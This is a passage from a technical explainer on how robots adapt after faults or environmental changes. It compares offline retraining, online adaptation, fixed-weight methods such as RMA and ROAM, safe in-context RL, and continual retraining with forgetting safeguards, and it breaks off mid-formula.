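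After a novelty, the baseline may be poor too. The frozen policy is the obvious baseline, but if it now makes the robot fall, the constraint only stops the learner from doing much worse than a robot that falls. The agent also has to find out how well its old policy works in the new conditions, although Wu and colleagues show that this adds little to the regret. Because the constraint applies to total reward, good earlier results can offset later losses. After 1,000 rounds of the baseline in the example above, the agent could earn nothing for the next 111 rounds without breaking the limit. This may be acceptable for a company's revenue but not for injuries.

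### Counting policy changes

In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) instead count how many times the policy collecting the data changes. If an algorithm deploys I policies, one after another, and each collects B steps of experience, its sample count is I × B and its deployment count is I. The lower I is, the more deployment-efficient the algorithm. They count deployments because safe learning methods often give no guarantee in practice when they use neural networks, so somebody has to validate each new policy before it runs, which takes time and money.

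An algorithm that needs few samples can still need many deployments. SAC, a popular learning method, updates its policy after every step, so it uses 100,000 to a million policies while learning a standard simulated task. BREMEN, a method built by Matsushima and colleagues, needs only 5 to 10. After each deployment, it trains several models of the environment on all the data so far, practises inside those models, and keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the latest data. It learned to control four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker, from batches of 100,000 or 200,000 steps. However, it needed substantially more samples than SAC did when SAC could update at every step.

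A low deployment count makes testing practical but does not limit harm. BREMEN's first policy acts at random, and a real robot taking 100,000 random steps would fall over many times. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 was a single policy change, but it reached most of the fleet.

### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. After a novelty, a delivery robot's frozen policy fails in 2% of its runs. Offline retraining needs 5,000 runs of data, and another 300 runs pass while engineers train the new policy, so the robot makes 5,300 runs with the old one:

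5,300 × 0.02 = 106 failures

With online adaptation, the robot initially does worse because it experiments. Its failure rate starts at 3%, falls in a straight line to 0.2% over 2,000 runs, and stays there for the remaining 3,300. The average rate during adaptation is 1.6%, so the total is

2,000 × 0.016 + 3,300 × 0.002 = 32 + 6.6 = 38.6 failures

A third option is to stop the robot, which causes no failures but provides no service and no data. If the retrained policy also fails in 0.2% of runs, the options differ only in these first 5,300 runs.

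Adapting online causes far fewer failures than retraining offline, and a somewhat higher initial failure rate would not change that. The initial rate would have to be about 9.7%, nearly five times that of the frozen policy, for the two methods to cause the same number of failures. The result depends more on how much data retraining needs. If it needed fewer than about 1,250 runs instead of 5,000, offline retraining would cause fewer failures. The comparison also assumes that runs under the old policy contain the data that retraining needs.

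Now suppose that some failures are catastrophic, such as a collision that injures a child. Among failures during the 2,000 adaptation runs, 1 in 50 is catastrophic, because the robot is trying movements that nobody has tested. Among all other failures, the share is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of catastrophes is then

online: 32/50 + 6.6/1,000 ≈ 0.65

offline: 106/1,000 ≈ 0.11

| Over 5,300 runs | Stop | Retrain offline | Adapt online |
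|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 | 106 | 38.6 |
| Regret, in successful runs lost | 5,289 | 95 | 28 |
| Expected catastrophes | 0 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Probability of at least one catastrophe | 0 | 10% | 48% |
| New policies | 0 | 1 | up to 2,000 |

The regret row assumes that the best possible policy would fail in 0.2% of runs, and the probabilities assume that runs are independent. Online adaptation has the lowest regret of the three options. It causes far fewer failures than offline retraining, though stopping causes none. But it is several times worse than offline retraining when measured by catastrophes, so a count of failures that ignores severity can mislead.

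Offline retraining has fewer expected catastrophes whenever more than about 1 in 320 of the failures during adaptation are catastrophic, so the reversal does not require a share as high as 1 in 50. Whether offline retraining is better overall depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary failure. With the original figures, the methods do equal expected harm if one catastrophe is as bad as about 126 ordinary failures. Few people would say that injuring a child is only 126 times as bad as dropping a parcel. But a fall that wrecks the robot might be less than 126 times as bad as a fall that wrecks the cargo.

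### Why long-run average reward is a poor measure

Researchers who study agents that never stop learning often score them by their long-run average reward,

ρ = lim (1/T) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  as T → ∞

If every failure is reversible, the learning period doesn't affect this average, because any finite loss divided by T approaches zero as T grows. A robot that relearns to walk in four minutes gets the same score as one that takes a year and falls a thousand times, provided they end up walking equally well.

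Permanent failures make the problem worse. Behdin and colleagues explain that the long-run average is meaningful only if the environment is at least weakly communicating, which roughly means that the agent can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. The average then does not depend on where the agent starts. Irreversible failures and shutdowns break this condition because they split the states into groups with no way back from one to another. Behdin and colleagues warn that the average may then hide real differences between agents.

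For example, suppose that a catastrophe ends the delivery robot's service for good and it earns nothing afterwards. Once it has adapted, 0.2% of its runs fail and 1 in 1,000 of those failures is catastrophic, so it can expect to make 500,000 runs before a catastrophe. If it stayed as dangerous as at the start of adaptation, when 3% of runs failed and 1 in 50 of those failures was catastrophic, it could expect to make about 1,700. The long-run average reward is zero in both cases, because a catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually and be followed by an endless period without reward. It would make more sense to compare the total reward over a realistic service life and also report P_irr for the same period.

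Behdin and colleagues suggest another alternative, deviation regret, which assesses an agent in the situations it actually encounters. Such a measure has to count a permanent loss against the action that caused it, because a robot that has broken its leg may afterward be doing as well as any robot with a broken leg could.

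## Adapting without changing the network's weights

The harm done during a learning period depends partly on how long it lasts, and developers can shorten it by having the robot do most of its learning beforehand. They train the robot under many conditions, usually in simulation, and then leave the network's weights unchanged. In use, the robot collects evidence about its current conditions and acts on it. Ni and colleagues count this as adaptation. It can take much less than the four minutes that Domberg and Schildbach's simulated ANYmal needed to steady its gait, because the robot has already learned to limp and only has to find out that it should.

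### Estimating hidden conditions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) designed Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*) to let a four-legged robot adjust to new ground or a new load within a fraction of a second. They ruled out training the robot in the new conditions, because a robot that cannot yet walk on rocks would fall often while it collected data. Even three to five minutes of such walking might be impractical, and an earlier method needed four to eight minutes.

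A robot usually has no sensor for the friction under its feet or the strength of its motors. But when the controller commands a joint to move, the difference between the command and the actual movement depends on the load, the ground and the motors. RMA therefore infers these conditions from the last half second of states and actions.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies the true conditions as a vector eₜ of 17 numbers, which include friction, payload and motor strength. A network μ compresses these into eight numbers, and the policy π uses them to choose an action:

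zₜ = μ(eₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Here xₜ is the robot's state, and the action aₜ is a set of target positions for its 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so the eight numbers come to encode whatever information about the conditions is useful to the policy.

A physical robot has no access to eₜ, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module φ, learns to estimate zₜ from the past 50 steps:

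ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

The correct zₜ is available in simulation, so φ can learn by minimising the squared error ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖². During this phase, the simulated robot walks using φ's estimates, which are random at first. Training only on recordings of good walking would not have prepared φ for a stumbling robot.

On the physical robot, φ produces a new estimate ten times a second, and π issues joint targets a hundred times a second using the latest estimate. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the A1, a fairly cheap robot made by Unitree. It crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% going down steps on a hiking trail. Its training had included no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs.

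The estimate does not have to be physically correct. If a heavier load and weaker motors require the same change of gait, φ does not need to distinguish them. But the two may require different changes if only one motor is weak, like the one in the inspection robot's right hind knee. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength in training only between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal value. Strength is not the same as speed, but a knee that moves at a third of its normal speed is probably far outside the conditions φ was trained on.

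The module would still produce eight numbers, with no sign that the robot's condition was unfamiliar. They might be the numbers it gives for a heavy payload, because a loaded leg also lags behind its commands. The policy would then compensate for a load that isn't there, perhaps by pushing harder with the bad knee. If training had included single slow joints, the same module might have identified the fault within half a second, before the first fall.

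Some later methods add other inputs to the estimate, and some make no estimate at all. Chen, Chada and colleagues (2023) report in *Adapt On-the-Go* that other groups' robots chose suitable behaviour from depth images as well as from the recent movements of their joints. Kumar and colleagues had also tried giving the history directly to the policy, without a separate module, but the gaits were unnatural and the combined network could run only ten times a second on the robot's computer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless give the history to a single network. They have been tested on simulated robots and on a robot arm, where a slow controller does not cause a fall.

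### Choosing among learned behaviours

A robot can also compare behaviours it has already learned, without estimating the conditions. Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM), a method by Chen and colleagues, starts from a set of these behaviours, such as walking normally or limping with one joint frozen. Each behaviour i has its own policy πᵢ and value function Vᵢ(s), which estimates the return from following that policy from state s.

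They designed ROAM for "single-life" deployment, in which the robot has one attempt at its task and nobody repairs it or puts it back at the start. It therefore has to adapt within a single episode. At every step, the robot calculates the value of each behaviour in its current state and picks behaviour i with probability

P(i | s) = exp(Vᵢ(s)) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ(s))

It then takes one action from that behaviour's policy and chooses again at the next step. The exponential makes small differences in value matter, so a behaviour whose value is 5 points higher than another's is about 150 times as likely to be picked.

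This rule works only if the values are comparable, and at first they are not. Each value function has learned from the states that its own behaviour visited, and value functions are often too optimistic about unfamiliar states. Normal walking rarely involves a dragging leg, for example, so its value function may predict a high return in exactly the states where normal walking fails. Before deployment, Chen and colleagues therefore train the value functions further on stored data, with the loss

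L = (1 − β) L_Bellman + β L_CE

L_Bellman is the usual error of a value function, which measures how far its prediction is from the reward received plus the predicted return from the next state. L_CE is a cross-entropy loss. For a state s that behaviour j visited, it is

L_CE = −log [ exp(Vⱼ(s)) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ(s)) ]

Minimising L_CE raises the value of behaviour j in the states it visited and lowers the values of all other behaviours there. In a simulation with frozen joints, a behaviour's average value in states it had visited hardly changed, from 779.2 to 778.7, but its average value in states other behaviours had visited fell from 746.4 to 542.9.

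Chen and colleagues prove that if behaviour i visits a state far less often than behaviour j does, a large enough β guarantees Vᵢ(s) ≤ Vⱼ(s). The proof assumes an exact table of values with no sampling or approximation error, which a neural network cannot provide. It also shows only that the more familiar behaviour gets the higher value, and that behaviour may not be the better one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROAM may fail when the worse behaviour is both more familiar with a state and overvalued there from the start. If no behaviour has visited anything like the current state, the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

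#### Tests in simulation and on a physical robot

In simulation, a Go1, another four-legged robot from Unitree, had to walk ten metres within 10,000 steps. In one test, it had nine limps, each learned with a different joint frozen. Every 100 steps, the simulator froze one of three other joints. In the other test, it had four gaits, each learned with one slippery foot. Every 50 steps, the simulator made one or two feet more slippery than they had been in training.

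ROAM finished more than twice as fast, on average, as the next best method in both tests. The full method also updates the chosen behaviour's weights, but most of the benefit came from choosing the behaviour. Selection alone took an average of 1,565 steps with frozen joints and 1,268 with slippery feet, and weight updates reduced the averages to 1,199 and 1,018. A single policy that adapted only by updating its weights took 3,797 and 8,089. These averages are rough, since a separate comparison with the same β gave 628 and 772 steps for ROAM.

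ROAM also beat RMA, which did especially badly with frozen joints. But Chen and colleagues trained RMA only in the four or nine conditions that ROAM's behaviours came from, whereas Kumar and colleagues' method relies on training in a wide range of conditions. The result shows that ROAM does better than RMA when training covers few conditions.

Chen and colleagues used five behaviours on a physical Go1: normal walking and four limps, each with a frozen joint in a different leg. They compared ROAM with normal walking and with a classifier, a separate network that picks a behaviour based on the current state. Each method had three trials per task. The table gives the average time and the average number of falls, including occasions when the robot needed readjusting.

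| Task | Normal walking | Classifier | ROAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling 6.2 kg of luggage | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
| Pulling a load that changes between 2.4 and 4.2 kg | 32 s, 1 fall | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Walking with roller skates on the front feet | did not finish | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1 fall |

Three trials are very few, but the differences are large for the heavy luggage and the roller skates. None of the robot's behaviours had been trained for these tasks. With the luggage, the robot often chose the limp for the leg tied to it and pulled itself along with its other three legs.

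The inspection robot needs to do much the same. When its right hind knee lags, its joint angles and speeds should resemble those from the limp with that knee frozen, and that limp should have the highest value. The match is imperfect because a slow knee still moves. ROAM also uses only the current state, so the robot may return to its normal walk whenever the bad leg is on the ground and appears healthy. In the simulations, ROAM changed behaviour in about 12% of steps, and Chen and colleagues found no link between frequent switching and slow progress.

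ROAM always picks a behaviour, even when every option is poor, because the probabilities add up to one. Developers could add lying down to the list. But lying down earns no reward for forward movement, so its value would seldom be the highest unless they also trained the value functions to account for the harm a fall would do.

#### Searching a map of gaits

An older method relies on trials instead of value estimates. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a robot a precomputed map of thousands of ways to move, with a prediction of how well each would work. After being damaged, the robot used the map to decide what to try and found a working gait in less than two minutes. It did not need a diagnosis of the damage or a prewritten contingency plan.

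*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) summarises the search. The robot tries a gait that has a high predicted performance in the map and measures how well it works. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the result of one trial to predict the results of similar ones, then revises the map's predictions. Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best option in few trials, picks the next gait. If the robot had a bad knee in its right hind leg, the first few trials would lower the predictions for every gait that relies heavily on that leg, and the robot would soon switch to gaits that spare it.

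The search can correct a wrong prediction because the robot measures how each gait performs. But each measurement takes a trial, which can end in a fall. Chen and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume someone will reset the robot between attempts, which nobody can do in a single life. A later version, reset-free trial and error, avoids the resets. It learns a model of the damaged robot and plans its next moves with a tree search. Both versions fail if the map contains no gait that suits the damage. Two minutes of trials may also be too long for a robot beside fragile equipment.

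### Learning in context

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights. In-context reinforcement learning applies this idea to agents, using a policy that depends on the agent's history, as in the general form that Ni and colleagues describe. The policy can use whole earlier attempts, including failed ones, whereas RMA uses only the last half second of history and reduces it to an estimate of physical conditions.

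#### Trying something different

Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, trained policies on demonstrations to try something new on each attempt. Policies trained by ordinary imitation learning tend to repeat the most common action. If demonstrators usually reached for the left cup and occasionally for the right one, such a policy will keep reaching for the left cup even when it is the wrong one.

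To prevent this, they measure how widely a set of visited states covers the possibilities. If the number of states is finite, the coverage of a history h is

cov(h) = 1 / Σₛ [ 1/(N(s) + λ) ]

where N(s) counts the visits to state s and λ is a positive constant. With two states and λ = 1, two visits to the same state give a coverage of 0.75, while one visit to each gives 1. For images and joint angles, they use a similar formula on feature vectors.

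In training, the network learns to predict a demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's state, a history taken from other demonstrations, and the combined coverage of that history and what the demonstrator did next. In use, it receives the robot's own history and a high target for coverage, so it favours actions that demonstrators took on their way to places the robot has not yet been.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on 90 simulated kitchen and household tasks, without telling the policy which task to do. It needed between a third and half as many attempts as ordinary imitation. They then trained a policy on more than 60,000 recordings of people operating robots and ran it on a physical arm, which had to touch each of two objects within five attempts. The policy succeeded about 40% more often than either ordinary imitation or OpenVLA, a general robot policy with roughly 100 times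 as many parameters, and needed two fewer attempts on average. They ran eight trials for each of three tasks.

If the demonstrations included several limps, a robot with a bad knee could try them one by one. It would keep trying others even after finding the best one, because the training uses no reward and the policy looks for something new whether or not the last attempt worked. A person or another program has to detect that a limp is good enough and lower the coverage target. The policy also explores only behaviour that appears in the demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rules out random flailing, but they acknowledge that some tasks may require something no demonstrator did.

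#### Limiting the cost of adaptation

An agent that learns in context explores during deployment, so Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety limits must hold while it adapts as well as afterwards. The agent attempts a new task over K episodes and keeps its history from one to the next. If G(τₖ) is the return of episode k and C(τₖ) its total cost, the aim is to

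maximise E[ Σₖ G(τₖ) ]  subject to  E[C(τₖ)] ≤ δ for every k

where δ is a budget that the user sets. Their method, SCARED, trains a policy by reinforcement learning on many simulated tasks. At each step, the policy receives the history, including past costs, and the budget for the rest of the episode. Training maximises

E[ Σₖ G(τₖ) ] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[C(τₖ)] − δ)

The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget, and the multiplier λ grows as long as the worst episode exceeds it. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy is a stable end point of this training if and only if it solves the constrained problem. The proof does not guarantee that a trained network will stay within its budget on an unfamiliar task.

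SCARED was tested in simulation. In one task, an agent that sensed only its own position had to find a goal in a 9 × 9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles, and stepping on an obstacle added a cost of 1. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the tests. Other tasks involved vehicles with hidden hazards and running robots with a hidden speed limit. Over successive episodes, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell in every environment. It took more risks when its cost budget was larger, and nearly all its episodes stayed within budget. SafeMeta, a method that updates its weights for each new task, earned high returns on the running tasks but did not reduce its violations.

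A limit on expected cost still allows bad episodes. An agent with a budget of 10 could satisfy the limit with nine episodes that have a cost of 0 and one that has a cost of 100, since the average is 10. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also reported how often agents exceeded their budgets and by how much. They studied Safe AD, which had done worse than SCARED in the earlier tests. Safe AD trains a network to imitate recordings of another agent adapting, so that the network adapts in a similar way.

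They added a correction called A-Lag. A part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the agent makes costly actions less likely than they are under the trained policy π_θ:

π_λ(a) ∝ π_θ(a) · exp(−λ ĉ(a))

After each episode, λ rises if the episode went over budget and falls if it stayed under, while the weights remain fixed. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but a lower final return in four of them. With Ant, a four-legged runner, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes, about half of Safe AD's 35.6%, but its violations were about twice as large, so the average excess across all episodes was the same. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, A-Lag had the lower average cost but exceeded its budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes compared with 12.3% for Safe AD.

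Kwon and colleagues state that A-Lag does not guarantee the budget, partly because it predicts only the cost of the next step. A robot can take a low-cost step that leaves it off balance. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the same group, reweights a fixed policy's actions by predicted future cost rather than just the cost of the next step. A-Lag also starts each deployment with λ at zero, so it makes no correction during the first episode, when the agent has the least information.

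Of these tasks, the hidden speed limits are the closest to the failing knee. Suppose the knee tolerates slow walking but overheats above some unknown speed. An in-context policy could learn that speed from the costs it incurs and then stay below it, but the robot needs a signal, such as motor temperature, that registers a cost before the knee breaks. The budget also resets each episode, so if the operators allow one fall per episode and adaptation takes ten episodes, the robot can fall ten times without breaking the rule. Methods that keep an agent within a safe set aim for a stricter guarantee. The safe set contains the states or settings that, on current evidence, the agent can try without breaking a safety limit.

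### Conditions outside the training range

All these methods recombine what a robot learned in training, but they can still help it handle conditions it did not train on. The A1 managed steps without having trained on stairs, and the Go1 moved on roller skates using limps it had learned for frozen joints. Success depends on whether some trained response happens to suit the new condition, which developers cannot easily tell in advance.

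Training data can have gaps that are less obvious than a missing fault. Kwon and colleagues trained some models on data in which every episode began with the largest budget, and others on data with varied budgets. In the grid world, the models trained on a single budget earned less reward and incurred more cost when later given varied budgets. In the other environments, training on varied budgets did not consistently reduce cost.

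When a robot misjudges its situation, adapting can be worse than not adapting. In Chen and colleagues' luggage tests, the robot with the classifier fell slightly more often than the robot that walked normally, although it finished sooner and was the only one of the two to finish on roller skates. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that adding past observations to an imitation policy could make the policy considerably worse. ROAM depends on correcting overconfident values. With β at only 0.01, it needed 7,610 steps on average in the slippery-foot test, compared with 772 at 0.5.

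The inspection robot could fail in the same way. If it mistakes its slow knee for a heavy load, it may put more force through the damaged joint than the frozen policy would have. More evidence will not necessarily correct the mistake, because φ has only learned to describe the conditions it was trained on. If none of its existing behaviours suits the damaged knee, the robot has to stop or learn a new one, and learning one usually means changing the network's weights.

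## Retraining a policy while it works

To learn a new gait while in use, a robot must detect that something has changed, collect experience of the new conditions, update its networks, and eventually stop training. Domberg and Schildbach automated this loop. They ran it on a simulated two-legged stick figure, on the simulated ANYmal, and on a physical one-tenth-scale car that drove around a track in their laboratory.

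They built it on DreamerV3, a successor to the DreamerV2 of Balloch's lava experiments. Like its predecessor, it trains the policy mostly inside a learned model of the environment, called a world model. This model keeps a running summary hₜ of the past and an encoding zₜ of the current observation:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The model can estimate zₜ from hₜ before the observation arrives, and it predicts the sensor readings and the reward from hₜ and zₜ together. Repeating this step produces an imagined sequence, whose length Domberg and Schildbach set at 15 steps.

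### Detecting the change

The same predictions serve as an alarm. At each step the robot predicts the next n = 15 values of every sensor variable x, waits for the actual values and averages the error:

eₓ = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

The observation residual is the mean of eₓ over all variables, and the reward residual is the same calculation for the reward. In familiar conditions both stay roughly flat, so the program starts retraining as soon as either moves more than three standard deviations from its running mean.

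When Domberg and Schildbach moved the car's policy from the simulator to the real track, the observation residual surged at once and the reward fell soon after. They later pulled socks over the car's rear wheels to make them slip, but the residual hardly moved. The error for the car's turning speed did peak, but averaging it with the errors for the other variables diluted it. The reward gave a clearer signal, falling by about 20% as the car occasionally spun out in corners. A slow knee in a robot with dozens of sensor readings could go unnoticed in the same way until the robot began to stumble. Watching each variable separately would catch more faults but probably also raise more false alarms.

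A running mean may also miss gradual wear. If a motor weakens over weeks, the mean shifts along with the error, so the error may never stand out. Neither residual can reveal a shortcut that the robot never tries.

The method assumes that a robot will perform badly wherever its world model predicts badly, because the model and the policy learned from the same data. This is reasonable but not always true, since a change that doesn't affect the robot's task can also trigger the alarm.

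### Collecting experience

After the alarm, the robot carries on with its task and records what happens. Domberg and Schildbach exclude all earlier recordings from retraining, because these may reflect physics that no longer applies. They also keep DreamerV3's ordinary way of exploring.

An agent might find a new gait sooner by exploring differently. Balloch compared eleven exploration algorithms in grid worlds and on a simulated walker. Each agent first learned its task in an environment that stayed the same for five or ten million steps, then changed without notice while the agent had to keep learning. He sorted the algorithms by their exploration principle (what leads the agent to try something new) and their temporal locality (roughly, how long that principle applies).

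Algorithms that add randomness or encourage diverse behaviour did well. When a different key began to open the door, NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights, scored well on both adaptive efficiency and Tr-AUC. When the walker's thigh grew longer, NoisyNets and DIAYN, which trains an agent to develop many recognisably different behaviours, performed best. On the walker task, algorithms that had performed well before the change also tended to perform well after it, but there was no such pattern on the door task, so strong performance in training does not reliably predict which agent will adapt.

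The choice of exploration algorithm mostly affected how quickly agents adapted to a new barrier, but it could determine whether they adapted to a new shortcut at all. When lava became deadly, the agents had to find a way around it. In the runs that recovered, agents trained with RE3, which rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it has visited, did so much faster than those trained with plain PPO. When lava became harmless, agents trained with some algorithms found the shortcut and received more reward than before the change, while agents trained with others never found it.

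Missing a shortcut only makes an inspection robot less efficient, so its operators might reasonably prefer an algorithm that never looks for one. Noise in the weights could also make a physical walking robot fall.

### Updating the world model and the policy

As new recordings arrive, DreamerV3 refits the world model to them and trains the policy on imagined sequences. It replays recorded steps many times, so it needs far less real experience than a method that learns only from what the robot has just done. Falls in imagined sequences harm nobody, but for the first minutes after a fault, the world model still largely describes an undamaged leg, so the policy is trained for the robot as it was before the fault.

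Balloch's WorldCloner is meant to correct the model faster by using rules instead of network weights. Each rule predicts the result of an action in a range of situations. If the same result occurs just outside that range, the program widens the range. If a result contradicts the rule, the program splits the rule around the exception and adds a new rule for it. For example, if a rule predicts that stepping onto any lava square ends the episode, one harmless step is enough to contradict it, whereas a neural network might need many such steps before its prediction changed. The program then trains the policy in a simulation built from the revised rules.

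Balloch compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2 and with PPO, which has no world model. The results are averages over three runs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO; DreamerV2 never found the shortcut |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | WorldCloner and DreamerV2 adapted about equally fast; PPO did not regain the maximum reward |

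DreamerV2 probably missed the shortcut because of its world model. A policy that practises in a model where lava kills learns to avoid lava, so it never collects the experience that would correct the model. PPO has no world model, and its random actions eventually took it across the lava. WorldCloner also practises in a world model, so it too needs at least one real step onto the lava, but it can make full use of that step.

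The rules suit a world of squares, keys and doors. Rules of this kind would be much harder to write for the motion of a weak knee, which depends on continuous quantities such as load, angle and friction. The advantage over DreamerV2 was also limited to the shortcut.

### Deciding when to stop

A robot that goes on learning after it has recovered keeps taking risks for smaller and smaller gains. Domberg and Schildbach therefore monitor several signals besides the reward and the two residuals:

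- Dynamics loss measures how badly the world model predicts the next state.
- Advantage magnitude measures how far the results of the policy's actions differ from what the agent expected, and stays high while the agent is still finding substantial improvements.
- Value loss measures the error in the agent's predictions of long-term reward.

The program waits until the signals settle and stay settled. One signal is not enough because the policy trains inside the world model, and it can appear finished just because the model is still too crude to contain anything harder. The model can also appear finished, then become inaccurate again when the policy moves into unfamiliar states.

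The loop restored stable behaviour within minutes on each platform:

| Agent and change | Time until behaviour steadied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stick figure, one random joint's gear ratio halved | under 10,000 steps, 2 minutes | slightly less reward than before, with occasional trips |
| ANYmal, right hind leg slowed to a third | 5,000 steps, 4 minutes | stable walking in nine runs; a further run failed |
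| Model car, moved from simulator to track | about 10,000 steps, 8 minutes | reward close to the simulator's after about 40,000 steps |
| Model car, socks on rear wheels | about 10,000 steps | slower driving and slightly less reward |

In the car's first adaptation, much of the learning came after recovery. At first the car drove jerkily, got too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving steadied after eight minutes, but the program kept training it for about 25 more. For most of that time the car only learned to drive faster, and later it tried tighter corners and smoother steering. ANYmal also kept learning after its gait steadied, and the last run stopped 17,000 steps after the fault, or about 14 minutes at the same pace.

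The extra half hour of retraining improves the lap time on a test track but prolongs the danger in a plant full of pipes and people. The inspection robot, which only has to reach a safe zone, should therefore stop retraining sooner than the stranded rover. Domberg and Schildbach recommend task-specific thresholds for stopping, such as whether the robot can keep its balance. Operators also need a rule for abandoning retraining, since the signals in ANYmal's failed run never settled.

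Larger changes took longer to adapt to. The car needed four times as many steps to adapt to the real track as to the socks. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that, given enough time and a suitable algorithm, nothing fundamental prevents the method from adapting to any change. A handful of changes on three machines is slim evidence for that, and a physical robot may break before it finishes adapting.

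### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains on new data can lose abilities that the new data do not exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, so an update that improves one can weaken others. If the inspection robot spends a week limping along flat corridors with a damaged knee, it may get better at limping but lose the ability to climb stairs. It may also keep limping after a mechanic repairs the knee.

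An agent that stops using a skill also stops collecting the data that would maintain it. Some of its least-used skills are among the most important, such as catching itself after a slip or braking for a child. Losing one of these doesn't affect the reward until an emergency, when the agent has no time to relearn it. A classifier can forget too, but its developers can test it on a fixed set of old pictures after every update.

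Domberg and Schildbach deliberately accept forgetting because, they argue, old knowledge can be wrong after a change. For example, a car that kept training on data from before the socks might go on taking corners too fast. But when an old condition returns, the agent may need another learning period. They suggest preparing the agent for several tasks in advance if developers know which changes will recur.

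Older methods keep knowledge of different situations separate. Domberg and Schildbach describe one from 2006 that creates a new predictor and policy whenever no existing predictor fits. This keeps the old policies intact, but each new situation requires training from scratch. Other researchers mix old recordings with new ones, which preserves more skill but slows adaptation if the old recordings no longer apply.

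#### Protecting the important weights

Developers can also let all the weights change but make some changes expensive. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train a policy in a simulator with widely varying physics and then let it adapt on the real machine. Before the transfer, they save the trained weights θ* and calculate the importance of each weight i:

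Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over states and actions from the simulator. If Fᵢ is large, a small change in that weight strongly affects which actions the policy chooses. During adaptation, the network minimises

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The second term, which comes from a method called elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to important weights. With λ = 1, shifting a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss, while the same shift in a weight of importance 0.1 adds only 0.0005. Adaptation therefore happens mostly in the weights that mattered least to the original policy.

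The reinforcement learning part also limits a safety cost. If the cost is clearly over its limit, the update only reduces cost, and if it is clearly under, the update only increases reward. Near the limit, the update does both, and if the two gradients conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

Josifovski and colleagues tested this on a KUKA industrial arm that had to move its tip to a target and hold it there by turning two joints. An episode lasted up to ten seconds and ended early if a joint reached its rotation limit, which counted as a safety violation. In the simulator, the policy was trained on all four targets together over 12,800 episodes, with noisy sensors and joint stiffness that varied a hundredfold. It then adapted to one target at a time over 100 episodes, or at most 17 minutes of movement per target. Training on one target risks making the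 network forget the other three. The safety limit during adaptation was a tenth of the limit in pretraining, to discourage dangerous movements.

They report that the policy came to fit the real system while minimising safety risks and without forgetting the general skill it learned in the simulator. However, a robot that falls downstairs cannot stop and return to its starting position, as an arm that reaches a joint limit can. The penalty also protects old behaviour even when it is no longer right. If walking on a damaged knee requires changing the weights that mattered most for healthy walking, a large λ will slow the recovery and a small one will allow forgetting.

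### Practice on physical robots

Most of these experiments took place in simulation. On physical robots, each failed attempt takes time and may break something, and someone often has to put the objects back. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, finds that robots carry out more and more tasks on their own while people still largely drive their improvement. People review the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures and choose which updates to keep. Several results from 2026 reduce this work considerably, but the robots still learned during practice sessions rather than while doing a job.

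#### Correcting the weakest steps

A robot fails a multi-step task if it fails any one step. If its chances of success on three steps are 95%, 95% and 55%, it completes the task about half the time. Raising the weakest step to 95% increases the overall success rate to 86%. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, built a system called PARTS that practises only the weak steps. It starts with a version of π0.5, a general robot policy that takes images and instructions as input, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of the task.

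PARTS leaves this base policy frozen and trains a small network for each weak step. Leaving out some smoothing and the robot's command limits, the command is

aₜ = āₜ + B ⊙ M ⊙ uₜ

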